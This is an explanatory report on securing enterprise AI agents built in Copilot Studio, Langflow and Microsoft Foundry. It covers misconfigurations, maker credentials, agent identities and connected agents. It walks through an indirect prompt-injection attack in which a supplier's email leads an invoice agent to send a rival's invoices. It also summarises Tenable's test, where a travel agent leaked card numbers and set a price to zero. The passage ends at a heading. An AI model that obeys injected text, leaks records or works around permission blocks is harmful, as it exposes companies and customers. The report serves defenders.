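# Securing enterprise AI agents: risks and controls in low-code tools, code-based development and cloud hosting

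## What is an enterprise agent made of, and what does low-code or high-code building change?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A chatbot produces text, while an agent can also look up a record, change it, send an email or run a program, often taking several steps in a row without anyone approving each one. Companies use agents for work that used to go through shared inboxes and ticket queues, such as questions about leave or late invoices. They build them in two broad ways. In low-code building, a person assembles the agent using menus, diagrams or plain-language instructions, with little or no programming. In high-code building, a programmer writes the agent, usually with a framework (a library of ready-made parts) and a cloud service that runs it.

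With either low-code or high-code tools, the company ends up with software that reads text from outsiders and has permission to act on internal systems. What an attacker can reach depends on how the company built the agent and who runs each of its parts.

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for monitoring and managing agents, since the product launched in May. The figure comes from the product's seller and counts registrations, so it does not show what share of companies rely on agents. One company may have registered thousands, and an agent that somebody built for a test and forgot may be counted the same as one that handles payments every day.

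### The parts and the loop

A hypothetical company makes industrial pumps and buys from about four hundred suppliers. Its accounts staff spend much of each morning answering emails from suppliers asking when they will be paid, and the company wants an agent to do this instead.

An enterprise agent is built around a language model, which reads and produces text. The builder gives the agent standing instructions, such as to answer questions about invoices and never discuss one supplier's account with another. Knowledge sources supply reference material, such as a document on payment terms. Tools are functions the agent can call, for example to find an invoice by its number, check the payment calendar or send an email. Memory keeps information between conversations, such as the fact that a certain supplier writes in German. The agent's identity is the account it uses to sign in to other systems.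 The agent runs on a machine owned by the company or a cloud provider.

Microsoft calls the program that connects these parts the harness, a term from coding agents, according to powerplatstack in *Copilot Studio's New Harness*. The harness runs the agent loop. Suppose a supplier emails to ask whether the company has paid invoice 4417. The harness sends the model the instructions, the email and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to call the invoice tool with the number 4417. The harness makes the call, adds the result ("approved, due 30 November") to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which then requests the payment calendar. On the third pass, the model produces a reply and a request to send it. The loop ends when the model requests no more tools or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

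The model produces text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary program code then calls the finance system with credentials the company supplied, so the model never accesses that system directly. A defender can therefore intervene at the text that goes into the model and at the tool call that comes out.

An agent also chooses its tools based on text. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing productivity with Generative AI*, a Copilot Studio agent matches a request to tools by their names, parameters and descriptions, then generates a plan that sets the order of the steps. Whoever writes a tool's description therefore has some influence over when the agent uses it.

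The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets agents find and call tools on separate servers, which other companies may run. When an agent connects to a server, it requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, which are added to the text given to the model. If the company that runs the pump maker's freight system offered an MCP server, the invoice agent could check a delivery without anyone writing new code to connect the two systems.

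Instructions, emails, tool results and tool descriptions all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call it indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a supplier's email or an attached PDF. An attacker can then reach the agent by emailing the company's invoice address, without needing an account at the company.

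### The invoice agent in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's low-code tool for building agents. Customers use it in a browser, and Microsoft runs the underlying infrastructure. The person who builds an agent is called the maker, and Microsoft does not expect makers to be programmers. *Agents that are persistent* (Moore, 2026) gives the example of an HR specialist who has never heard of agent architectures and builds a solution by describing how the company takes on new staff.

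At the pump company, the maker is a supervisor in accounts. She types a description of the agent and points it at the SharePoint folder that holds the payment terms. She adds two connectors (ready-made links to other systems, with stored credentials), one for the finance system and one for Outlook. She sets an incoming email as the trigger, tries a few questions in the test window and publishes. Microsoft's *Tour your agent in Copilot Studio* describes the screens she uses, which cover instructions, knowledge, tools, triggers, other agents and topics. She can do all this in an afternoon, and she may never open the setting that determines whose permissions the connectors use.

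Microsoft's own Defender researchers use a very similar agent in a security scenario. It starts whenever a message reaches an invoice mailbox, writes payment details into a customer database, sends the sender a confirmation and uses an uploaded finance policy to answer questions. This is an ordinary setup, and outsiders can start the agent whenever they like by sending a message to the mailbox.

Copilot Studio offers more than one harness. In the standard one, a component called the orchestrator can follow a topic or combine topics, tools and knowledge sources into its own plan while the agent runs. A topic is part of a conversation that the maker lays out in advance as connected steps, with questions and conditions. The newer harness takes a goal and lets the model revise its plan as results come in. Pentyala (2026), in *copilot studio harnesses understanding the github copilot harness*,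 ranks it as the most capable of three. Microsoft launched it as the GitHub Copilot harness and renamed it the Microsoft Copilot harness in October 2026.

Microsoft's product update *New and improved* lists what surrounds the model in the newer harness. Skills are packages of instructions that several agents can share. Memory, still in preview, retains a user's preferences and habits. MCP servers and other agents can serve as tools. Each task runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code inside it can reach. Since July 2026, Copilot Studio has also given every new agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, so that administrators can set access for each agent separately. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) adds agent accounts and a memory for whole business processes. It describes agents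 that belong to the organisation and stay in place when employees leave their roles.

The choice of harness changes how an agent behaves. In internal tests, Microsoft (2026) compared the two designs on the same tasks and found that the newer one raised pass rates by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and by 22.1 points with an Anthropic model, while swapping the model made little difference. After a tool call failed, agents on the newer harness kept working on the problem in 84 to 91 per cent of cases, against fewer than 7 per cent on the standard one. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and Microsoft presents the persistence as a gain. It would usually benefit the pump company, but it is less desirable when a permission has correctly blocked the call and the agent looks for a way around the block.

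Pluto Security studied the platform by building test agents and examining what they left behind. Its undated study covers agents that use topics, so some findings may not apply to the newer harness. It identified five channels that feed content into the orchestrator's reasoning: the user's message, responses from web addresses configured by the maker, the instructions of connected agents, the tool descriptions of MCP servers, and knowledge sources such as web search. The chat window did not show the user which channel had supplied a given sentence. A single turn could also pass through three models from two companies, because the orchestrator, the tool for extra prompts and the tool that operates a browser each had its own default model.

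Pluto also found that Copilot Studio writes each conversation to Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, about half an hour after the session ends. The entry includes the orchestrator's reasoning in readable text, so an investigator, or anyone else whose role allows them to read the table, can see why the agent picked a tool. If the invoice agent reasons about a supplier's bank details, they can see those too.

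Pluto logged the traffic to a test MCP server and found that Copilot Studio fetched the list of tools again at the start of every chat session. The server's operator could therefore change a tool's description after the maker had approved it, and the new wording took effect in the next session with no notice to the maker. Each connection also gave the server the agent's name and application ID and the user's licence category.

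### The same agent in Langflow

Suppose the pump company's IT department wants to keep supplier data off other companies' platforms. An analyst installs Langflow, an open-source visual builder, on a company server. He drags boxes for the incoming email, the instructions, the model and the finance lookup onto a canvas and connects them with lines. To him, this feels much like working in Copilot Studio.

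However, the company now runs a web application, a database and a store of keys for the model and the finance system, and Microsoft won't patch any of them. Someone has to decide whether the builder's login page can be reached from the internet and notice when the project releases a security fix. In a company of this size, that may well be the analyst who installed the builder and has since moved on to other work.

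Langflow's boxes are also pieces of Python code that a builder can open and rewrite. Running a visitor's code would be a malfunction on an ordinary website, but tools like Langflow do it by design. Their safety therefore depends on whether the server checks who is sending the code. Without that check, an outsider could run programs of their choice on the server, which is called remote code execution and is one of the most serious kinds of software flaw.

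Two older terms from software security help compare the builds. An attack surface is all the points where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out of it. The supplier's email is already part of that surface, and self-hosting adds the builder's web pages, its programming interface and the server underneath. A trust boundary is the line where data or a request passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where a check belongs. Engineers know how to guard a boundary like the login page, but the one between the supplier's email and the company's own instructions is harder to guard because the model receives both in the same text.

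### The same agent in code

For the third build, the company gives the job to a developer, who uses Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform for building and running AI applications. (Amazon sells a comparable service, Bedrock AgentCore.) She can choose how much of the agent to write. With the Microsoft Copilot harness, in public preview since 28 October 2026, she declares the agent in a definition file and Microsoft runs the loop and the sandbox (Hollan, 2026, *Introducing the Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry Agent Service*). She provides the procedures, knowledge and tools, and configures how each tool authenticates and which actions need approval. Alternatively, she can use a hosted agent, where she supplies the program and Foundry runs it.

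The names "low-code" and "high-code" can mislead. Microsoft now uses the same harness for Copilot Studio and Foundry's managed option, and a Foundry developer may never write an agent loop. She does get finer control over how the agent connects to other systems. For example, she can write a tool that returns the status of one invoice, and only to the supplier who sent it, whereas a general connector to the finance system might expose the whole ledger. This applies least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. The invoice agent needs permission to read payment dates, but not to change bank account numbers.

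Hollan also notes that developers can keep the agent's definition in source control with the rest of their code. Source control then records each change to the instructions, and the company can require a second person to read the change before it takes effect.

Writing an agent in code makes all of this possible but doesn't guarantee any of it. In a developer tutorial from August, Microsoft (2026) shows how to attach MCP servers to an agent written in .NET. The sample starts one server with file access on the developer's own machine and connects to another over the internet. It uses a wildcard to enable every tool on both servers. The developer also supplies the function that answers the agent's permission requests, and the program will run even if that function always approves them. Samples are meant to be short, but developers are known to copy them, so the wildcard may end up in other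 agents.

### Who controls each part

| Part | Copilot Studio | Langflow on a company server | Code on Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider runs it; maker picks from a list | Maker picks; a model company or the customer runs it | Provider runs it; developer picks |
| Instructions | Maker | Maker | Developer |
| Knowledge sources | Maker connects them; customer controls the originals | Maker connects them; customer controls the originals | Developer connects them; customer controls the originals |
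| Tools | Maker selects; provider or an outside company runs them | Maker selects or writes; customer or an outside company runs them | Developer selects or writes; developer, provider or an outside company runs them |
| Agent loop | Provider | Customer, using open-source code | Provider for a declared agent; developer for a hosted one |
| Identity and permissions | Provider issues the identity; maker and administrators set its reach | Customer | Provider issues the identity; developer and administrators set its reach |
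| Memory and records | Provider stores them; customer controls access | Customer | Provider and developer, depending on the design |
| Servers and updates | Provider | Customer | Provider for the service; developer for packages in her own code |

Cloud companies call this division shared responsibility: the provider secures the service, and the customer secures what it builds and stores there. The provider is responsible for much less in the Langflow column. In every column, the customer is responsible for the instructions and for deciding what the agent may do.

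Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* states that customers are "solely responsible for the design, development, and implementation" of their agents. The statement appears in a notice mostly about medical uses, but it applies to any agent. Pluto Security quotes similar wording from Microsoft that makes customers responsible for the tools on an outside MCP server once a maker connects it.

However, "the customer" is several people. At the pump company, the supervisor in accounts chose the tools, an administrator she has never met set the access rules, and the finance director will answer for a wrong payment. Each could reasonably assume that another had checked the agent. The platform can make checking even harder. Pluto Security found that a maker in Copilot Studio could add a subordinate agent to another team's agent, and that makers on that team with only the default role could not read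 the subordinate agent's instructions.

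## Who can reach an agent, and whose permissions does it use?

When several people each partly supervise an agent, it tends to keep the settings its maker first chose. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers described ten common misconfigurations that leave Copilot Studio agents open to misuse. In their example, a support team member connects a help desk agent to an internal database through an MCP tool so that it can look up customers, then turns off the sign-in requirement because the agent is only for colleagues. By Microsoft's count, this agent has more than half of the ten faults. An attacker could exploit it without finding any flaw in the software.

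The researchers write that they see such faults repeatedly, but they don't report how many agents they examined or what share had each fault. A company can therefore use their list to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely it is to find each fault. Microsoft sells Defender, the product it recommends for the search. Each fault comes with a ready-made Defender query, so a Defender customer can count the faults among its own agents.

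### The ten misconfigurations

Copilot Studio keeps agents, data and connections in containers called environments. Administrators can attach rules to an environment, and these rules apply to every maker who works in it.

| Group | Misconfiguration | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The maker shares the agent with the whole organisation | Sharing limits for the environment |
| Access | Anyone can use the agent without signing in | A sign-in rule for the environment |
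| Credentials | The agent acts with its maker's permissions | A block on maker credentials |
| Credentials | Passwords or keys sit in the agent's topics or actions | Storage in Azure Key Vault, a separate store for secrets |
| Outbound actions | The agent sends risky web requests | A data policy that restricts the HTTP action |
| Outbound actions | The agent can email company data to outsiders | Limits on email actions, fixed recipients, human approval |
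| Outbound actions | The agent has MCP tools that nobody reviews | Data and connector policies that restrict MCP servers |
| Neglect | The agent plans its own steps without written instructions | Clear instructions and training for makers |
| Neglect | Agents, connections or actions lie unused | Regular inventory reviews, with quarantine for stale agents |
| Neglect | The agent's owner has left or has a disabled account | A new owner, or quarantine and deletion |

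Administrators can enforce the access rules without anyone's cooperation. Fixing missing instructions and pasted passwords depends much more on makers. Microsoft's advice includes showing them a welcome message with good practices, but the pump company's supervisor could dismiss it immediately.

When a maker selects "No authentication", anyone with the link can use the agent. Copilot Studio shows a warning during building and again at publishing, but does not block the choice. An administrator can remove this option. In a notice about a feature due on 21 December 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a setting that requires sign-in for every agent in an environment. *Copilot Studio vs Microsoft Foundry*, an unofficial and anonymous security guide, claims that any user can switch another person's agent to no authentication, but describes no test of this. If the claim is right, the setting would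 help with that problem too.

Sharing an agent with the whole company limits access to employees, but an attacker who takes over one junior account can then use every agent shared this way. In a managed environment, administrators can cap how many people are given access to an agent.

Sign-in rules don't restrict the pump company's suppliers, who start the invoice agent by email. According to Microsoft, administrators can use a data policy to stop makers from adding such triggers, but that would prevent the pump company's agent from doing the job it was built for.

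The outbound faults concern where an agent can send information. Ready-made connectors provide identity checks, validation and rate limits. Copilot Studio's HTTP action lets a maker skip those protections and send a request straight to a web address. Makers may add such a request for a quick test, or copy a sample that sends data unencrypted, and then leave it in the published agent. Administrators can allow the action where agents are developed and block it where the company publishes them.

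Email is risky when the model chooses the recipient while the agent is running, because a prompt injection could make it send company data to an outsider. Microsoft recommends restricting email to approved domains or fixed recipients. The invoice agent replies to about four hundred suppliers, so a single fixed recipient won't work. Its maker could instead have the email tool take the address from the supplier's record, so that the model wouldn't choose the recipient.

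MCP tools are on the list because makers copy them from one agent to another and leave them active when they are no longer needed. Copilot Studio adds each MCP server as a connector, so administrators can govern it with the same policies. Unused agents raise a similar problem, because a published agent still answers calls after months without use and may still have a working connection to the finance system. Microsoft's queries flag published agents that have been dormant for 30 days.

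### Maker credentials

A connector usually has to sign in to the other system with an account. With end-user credentials, the agent asks each person to sign in and uses that person's account. With maker credentials, it always uses the account of the person who built it. Microsoft warns that users could then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits.

Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority that its user lacks, and the user can trick it into using that authority on their behalf. Suppose the pump company also publishes its invoice agent in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, so that staff can ask about payments. A warehouse clerk asks about an invoice she has no right to see. The finance system checks the permissions of the signed-in account, which belongs to the supervisor. The clerk may not need to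 trick the agent, because it will answer an ordinary question.

Two formulas give the difference. The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, and scope(agent) means everything the agent's tools can do or read:

- With end-user credentials, user u reaches permissions(u) ∩ scope(agent).
- With maker credentials, every user reaches permissions(maker) ∩ scope(agent).

In an example with invented numbers, the pump company's finance system holds 20,000 records, and the agent's connector covers the 12,000 about invoices and suppliers. The supervisor's account can open 9,000 of those, and the clerk's can open 150. The clerk can reach only her 150 records through the agent if it uses end-user credentials, but if it uses maker credentials, she can reach 9,000, and so can an intern who has no access to the finance system. If the supervisor is promoted and can open all 12,000, everyone who uses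 the agent can reach them too, even though nobody has changed its settings.

Under the second formula, restricting the agent's tools is also a partial remedy. If its only finance tool covers just the 2,500 unpaid invoices, no user can reach more than those records through it, even with the supervisor's account. A tool that returns only the payment date exposes even less, because it leaves out the bank details.

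The same applies to actions. Many companies separate duties, so that the employee who enters a supplier's new bank account can't also approve it. If the supervisor's connector can approve changes, a clerk could enter one in the finance system and then ask the agent to approve it. The entry and the approval would come from different accounts, so the finance system would accept the change.

BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of an agent in Slack, a chat service, that answers questions about tickets in Jira, a work-tracking system. If the agent runs on its maker's Jira account and every Slack user can talk to it, guest subcontractors can read tickets that their own accounts wouldn't show them. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for managing privileged access, but the example follows directly from how the setting works.

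Makers often have an understandable reason to choose their own credentials. In a Microsoft forum, Duffy (2026) described an agent meant to answer colleagues' questions with data from ServiceNow, a system for managing service requests. He had read-only access and wanted the agent to use it for everyone. Microsoft's answer didn't work, but a colleague told him about maker-provided credentials, which did. The forum's moderator then recommended Duffy's answer to others. His read-only access limited the damage a user could do, but every user could now see any data that the agent's tools could reach with his access.

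Passwords and keys written directly into an agent can expose more. A maker might paste an API key, a string that a program presents in place of a password, into a topic while testing and forget about it. Anyone who can read the agent's definition can then copy the key and call the other service directly, bypassing the limits on the agent's tools. The key keeps working until it expires or someone replaces it, and Microsoft notes that the usual replacement rules don't cover keys kept outside the company's secret store. Microsoft recommends keeping the key in Azure Key Vault and having the agent fetch it at run time through an environment variable, a named setting that points to the secret.

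### Which credentials are the default?

Microsoft's February post is inconsistent about which credentials tools use by default. In describing the fault, Microsoft explains that makers may allow author authentication, an older name for maker credentials, because it is the default for certain tools. It then writes, in its advice on prevention, that tools use end-user credentials by default.

Some of the confusion arises because Microsoft uses "default" for three different things, and its statements about them can all be true together. End-user credentials are the initial choice for connectors and flows (automated sequences of steps), according to a Microsoft page on the automatic security scan, and an earlier Microsoft version gives the same default under the older names. Microsoft's page for administrators states that end-user and maker credentials are both enabled by default, meaning that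 a maker may select either. The control that lets administrators forbid maker credentials is off by default, according to a Microsoft notice that the website itelio reproduced.

Microsoft doesn't name the "certain tools". BeyondTrust, whose researchers spent months reverse-engineering the platform, reports that Copilot Studio often selects maker credentials when a maker sets up a tool, but it doesn't say how many tools it checked. Duffy, by contrast, had to find the option and select it himself. Ordinary connectors and flows probably default to end-user credentials, with some exceptions. A maker can check which credentials her own agent uses by opening each tool's additional details.

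Administrators can also prevent the problem across an environment by blocking maker-provided credentials. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) dates the preview of this control to September 2025, and the notice on itelio's site scheduled general availability for 25 August 2026. Once an administrator turns the block on, every tool on every agent in the environment requires the user's own credentials. This includes existing agents, so people may suddenly see sign-in requests from an agent they have used for months.

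The block would stop the invoice agent, which starts when a supplier's email arrives. No employee is present to sign in at that point, and the supplier has no account in the finance system. Microsoft warns that agents with scheduled or automatic triggers fail under the block because they lack credentials. The same problem can occur when a person is present, because some publishing channels, including the demo website and mobile apps, don't support user sign-in for tools, according to Microsoft. Microsoft considers the maker's credentials suitable for low-risk tasks, such as looking up a weather forecast or the support number for a postal code, but handling payment records isn't low-risk.

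Microsoft has also planned a narrower check that stops makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe credentials. A second notice on itelio's site listed its public preview for 24 July 2026. The check would suit a company that wants makers to experiment with their own accounts and needs to step in only when other people get access.

### Agents that use other agents

A colleague can also borrow an agent's permissions by connecting a second agent to it. Microsoft introduced Connected Agents at its Build conference in 2025 so that makers could reuse each other's work. If one team has built an agent that writes and sends official emails, another team's agent can call it.

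Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* reports that Copilot Studio turned the feature on automatically for new agents. Other agents in the same environment could then use the knowledge, tools and topics that the maker had exposed. Copilot Studio gave the maker no list of the agents that had connected to hers. When another agent called hers, the call appeared on the caller's activity page but not on her agent's. An investigator who started with the misused agent's activity page, where most people would look first, would therefore find no trace of the call.

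Zenity demonstrated the risk with a customer support agent that sent email from its owner's mailbox. The company wanted customers to receive replies from the support address rather than from whichever employee was using the agent. The researchers built a second agent in the same environment, connected it to the support agent and sent emails that appeared to come from the company. They suggest that an employee who is about to leave could do the same. If that employee published the second agent without requiring sign-in, anyone on the internet could send email through it.

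The attacker in this demonstration already has access to the environment. Zenity advises companies to assume that any agent with the feature turned on is open to the whole internet. That is a cautious rule for makers, but it doesn't describe what happens by default, because someone inside still has to build and publish the second agent. Zenity also sells an inventory product that displays the missing connections, but its demonstration still supports the central finding that a colleague could use another maker's mailbox without her knowledge.

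Zenity describes the connection between agents as working by design, and its report includes no response from Microsoft. The setting isn't among the ten misconfigurations in Microsoft's February post. A maker can turn the setting off before publishing, and should do so at least for agents that hold sensitive knowledge or use her own credentials. Keeping agents in separate environments also helps, because Zenity found that the sharing covers agents in the same environment. Makers should also check whether someone else has attached a subordinate agent to theirs, which is the reverse connection that Pluto Security found.

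Reports that criminals already use Connected Agents in attacks are unconfirmed. ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in Copilot Studio's Connected Agents Feature* makes this claim without naming a victim or an attacker. Cyber Security News attributes a similar statement to Zenity, then describes Zenity's own demonstrations as the work of "threat actors". Underhill (2025), in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, describes the same research as a demonstration and reports no real attack. The claim may have started as a careless retelling of Zenity's demonstrations.

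### A separate identity for each agent

The invoice agent needs an account, and the supervisor's is a poor choice. It has permissions that she needs for other work, and the agent may stop working when the company closes her account. Microsoft addresses this with Entra Agent ID, a separate identity that new Copilot Studio agents now receive.

Whether this solves the confused deputy problem depends on how the agent gets access. To open a protected resource, a program first requests an Entra access token, a digital pass that the resource checks. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that each token has exactly one subject, the person or program that receives the access, and one audience, the resource that accepts the token.

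In delegated access, the agent works on behalf of a signed-in user. When the warehouse clerk opens the invoice agent in Teams, she signs in and the agent's application receives a token. The agent can't use that token with the finance system because the token's audience is the agent's application. If the company has registered the finance system in Entra, the agent can exchange the token there for a new one, with the clerk as the subject and the finance system as the audience. The finance system then applies the clerk's permissions, so she can reach permissions(u) ∩ scope(agent), which is her 150 records.

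In application-only access, the agent itself is the subject and no user is involved. Everyone who can start the agent reaches permissions(agent) ∩ scope(agent). The agent can therefore still be a confused deputy, because a supplier and the finance director would reach the same records through it. Giving the agent its own account improves on using the supervisor's because an administrator can let the invoice agent read only payment dates, while the supervisor needs more permissions to do her job. Sign-in records also name the agent instead of her.

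A separate identity can be riskier than maker credentials if an administrator gives it too much access. In Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365, an application permission to read mail covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator narrows it. *Copilot Studio vs Microsoft Foundry* rates application permissions as very high risk and maker credentials as high risk. This ranking is one person's judgement and isn't based on incident data, but it makes sense for an agent with access to everyone's mail. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, however, agents can't hold several powerful permissions, including the one that lets a program change any application in the directory.

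If an agent needs a mailbox or a place in a team's chat, an administrator can create a user account and link it to the agent's identity. In a preview feature, Microsoft uses such accounts to give agents their own security roles in Dataverse. However, an access policy can currently target these accounts only as a single group, so a company can't write one rule for an agent that reads public notices and another for an agent that handles payments.

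Tokens have an advantage over pasted keys because they expire. Each time an agent requests a new one, Entra rechecks the company's Conditional Access policies, which allow or refuse access based on conditions such as a user's location or signs that an account has been compromised. For delegated access, a policy can require a second proof of identity from the user. An agent with its own identity can't provide one, so the only restriction a policy can impose is to block it. None of these policies apply when an agent uses an API key, because the key never passes through Entra.

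Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* states that Entra enforces Conditional Access on a Copilot Studio agent's identity only when the agent runs in Teams. Elsewhere, agents call connectors through the older sign-in process, and separate connector and data policies restrict them. The pump company's clerk uses the agent in Teams, so a policy on the agent's identity could apply there, but that policy wouldn't cover the same agent when a supplier starts it by email. An Agent ID also doesn't remove the supervisor's credentials from a connector she has already set up, so someone still has to change that setting.

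Administrators do get a better view of what an agent can do, because Copilot Studio adds entries for the agent's connectors to its identity when a maker publishes it. An entry permits every operation the connector offers if the maker added the whole connector, but lists only the actions she picked if she chose them individually. An administrator could notice that the invoice agent can change supplier records when it only needs to read them. Custom connectors, MCP servers and direct links to web services don't add entries, though, so an agent may have more permissions than the administrator can see there.

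Companies can bring agents from other platforms into the same directory. Microsoft publishes guidance for connecting agents on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. Amazon and Google also have their own identity systems. A company comparing them with Entra should check whether an agent can act with the current user's permissions, whether it can have a narrow identity of its own, and which calls bypass the access rules. A separate directory entry doesn't establish any of this by itself.

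### Agents with older identities

The unofficial guide claims that older Copilot Studio agents, which it calls classic agents, fall outside Entra's protections, and Microsoft's documentation largely confirms this. Microsoft says Copilot Studio began creating agent identities automatically on 18 March 2026. Agents from before that date, or from organisations that hadn't joined the scheme or had opted out, may use an older kind of identity that Entra treats as a standard application. Agents with this older identity lack the access policies, audit records and lifecycle controls that Microsoft designed for agents.

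The guide overstates a few points. It claims that most existing agents are of the older kind but gives no count. Its comparison table says Conditional Access for agents doesn't apply to Copilot Studio, but Microsoft enforces it for newer agents in Teams. Older agents are also subject to some rules. Microsoft notes that Conditional Access policies can block existing agents, and administrators can find the relevant records under the agent's application entry. Another Microsoft page says governance features work for both kinds of identity during the transition but doesn't specify which features.

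Certain administrators can create new credentials for the older identities, but Copilot Studio gives these identities no permission to reach customer data. An attacker who obtained a token for one couldn't use it to open the finance system. The agent's connectors have their own credentials, which are the more valuable target.

A company can't convert an older agent by publishing it again. Someone has to create a new agent, copy the topics and settings by hand, reauthorise the connections and update every channel. Microsoft recommends deleting agents that nobody uses and rebuilding those with moderate use. For the busiest agents, it advises companies to wait for an automatic method because rebuilding could interrupt important work. On its application registration page, Microsoft promises a migration without downtime but gives no date. The agents that a company depends on most may therefore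 keep the weaker kind of identity longest.

Every Entra customer can use Agent ID, but Conditional Access for agents costs extra because it requires an Agent 365 licence for each user and a suitable Entra licence. Simform, a consultancy that sells agent projects, gives the list price of Agent 365 as 15 dollars per user per month. The price depends on the number of users rather than agents, so a company with 600 employees and five agents would pay 9,000 dollars a month for Agent 365 if every employee needed a licence.

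### Inventories and owners

An agent becomes orphaned when its owner leaves or the company disables the owner's account. It may keep running with old instructions and working connections while nobody reviews it. Microsoft recommends finding these agents in the Power Platform inventory, then quarantining them while administrators decide whether to assign a new owner or delete them.

No single list of agents is certain to be complete. According to a Microsoft page, the Power Platform inventory leaves out chatbots from the first version of Copilot Studio, which administrators must look up separately. The unofficial guide warns that counts differ between Microsoft portals. Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* announced that Agent 365 would become the main inventory and that the agent registry pages in Entra would disappear after 1 May 2026. Administrators who learned the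 old procedure may now be looking in the wrong place.

For each new agent identity, Copilot Studio names the agent's owner as its sponsor, the person who answers for its purpose and continued use. The supervisor in accounts would become the invoice agent's sponsor simply because she built it. Simform reports that Microsoft's overview describes an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager when a sponsor leaves, but Microsoft's detailed instructions require an administrator to set up a task for this. The task also needs the manager's name in the directory. If the supervisor left without both in place, the agent would keep running with her still listed as its sponsor.

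A company can avoid that gap by adding agents to the checklist it uses when people leave. Before closing the supervisor's account, it should find every agent she owns and every connector that uses her credentials. The two lists may differ, because another team's agent could use a connection she set up.

The analyst's Langflow agent is a harder case. It runs on the company's own server, so Copilot Studio never created an identity for it, and Microsoft's inventory of Copilot Studio agents won't include it. Unless the analyst registers it somewhere, the IT department may first learn of it from an unfamiliar sign-in to the finance system, and if he gave the agent his own password, that sign-in will appear to be his.

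## How does text that an agent reads become an action in company systems?

Through indirect prompt injection, a supplier who emails the pump company can use the agent's access to the finance system. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password, and the finance system receives what looks like an ordinary request from an account with permission to make it.

### From an email to a tool call

Suppose a supplier wants to know what the pump company pays a rival. The attack has five steps:

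1. The supplier sends an email to the invoice address. It opens with a normal payment query, followed by a passage that looks like a note from the pump company's own staff and asks for the rival's invoices.
2. The email triggers the agent, and the harness adds the full message to the text it sends to the model.
3. The model treats the extra passage as part of its task and requests the rival's invoices.
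4. The harness calls the finance tool with the agent's credentials. The finance system confirms that this account may read invoices and returns them.
5. The model writes a reply that includes the invoices and requests the email tool, which sends it. If the agent also had a tool for editing supplier records, the attack could end with a changed bank account number instead.

Only the model's reading of the email goes wrong. The mail server, the harness and the finance system all work as designed, so an investigator won't find a crash or a failed login.

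Programmers once had a similar problem with databases. Attackers typed database commands into website forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Programs can now send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. According to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, this is why Microsoft and its competitors have to rely on guardrails that limit the consequences.

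The kind of damage varies by tool. In Flowise, an open-source agent builder, an injection can lead to code execution. Coding assistants can pick up instructions from the files they read.

### Why a written rule is not an access control

The invoice agent's instructions tell it not to discuss one supplier's account with another. The model will usually follow this rule when it gets ordinary questions. But the rule and the attacker's passage both reach the model as text, and it may follow either one. An attacker who fails with one wording can try another.

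An access control is a check in ordinary program code, outside the model. It compares the account, the record and the requested action with a stored rule and refuses anything the rule doesn't permit, however the request is worded. If the finance system lets the agent's account read only payment dates, no email can make the agent fetch a bank account number from it. The finance system doesn't receive the agent's written instructions, so it can't enforce them. If those instructions are the only protection for the bank details, anyone who finds the right wording can get the details.

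### Tenable's travel agent

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a travel-booking agent that Tenable's researchers built in Copilot Studio. They connected it to a SharePoint file of invented customers and card numbers. The agent could create a reservation, retrieve one by its number with an action called "get item", and change one with "update item". A knowledge source held the prices of extras such as a spa day. The researchers gave the agent restrictive instructions, but it disclosed several customers' records, and Tenable counts this as a violation of the agent's core instruction.

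The attacker in this test was the person chatting with the agent, so this was a direct prompt injection. When the researchers asked which tools the agent had, it didn't tell them. They then presented much the same request as if it were part of the agent's instructions, and the agent listed every action with a description.

Getting the card data didn't require that trick. The researchers had chosen "get item" over a similar action called "get items" because they expected it to limit each user to one reservation at a time. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the tool repeatedly and returned all three customers' card details in one message. Each call fetched a single record, but nothing limited the number of calls or checked whose reservation it was.

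The researchers then got a free trip by telling the agent to change the price, which went from $1,000 to $0. The agent could do this because "update item", which customers needed for changing their dates or the number of guests, also covered the price field.

These results depended on how Tenable's researchers configured the agent. They put card numbers where the agent could read them, let one tool open every customer's reservation and let another overwrite the price. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* also attributes the problem to the agent's instructions and permissions rather than to a flaw in the platform's code. It adds that attackers could bypass identity checks. Any such check was probably part of the written instructions, because "get item" returned whichever reservation the agent requested.

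Tenable doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the test shows that these prompts can work but not how often. It also sells a product that finds this kind of exposure. But a maker could easily build the same agent from ready-made SharePoint actions, and might reasonably assume that "get item" protects other customers. Tenable recommends splitting sensitive data into separate stores and limiting updates to specific fields.

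### Zenity's customer service agent

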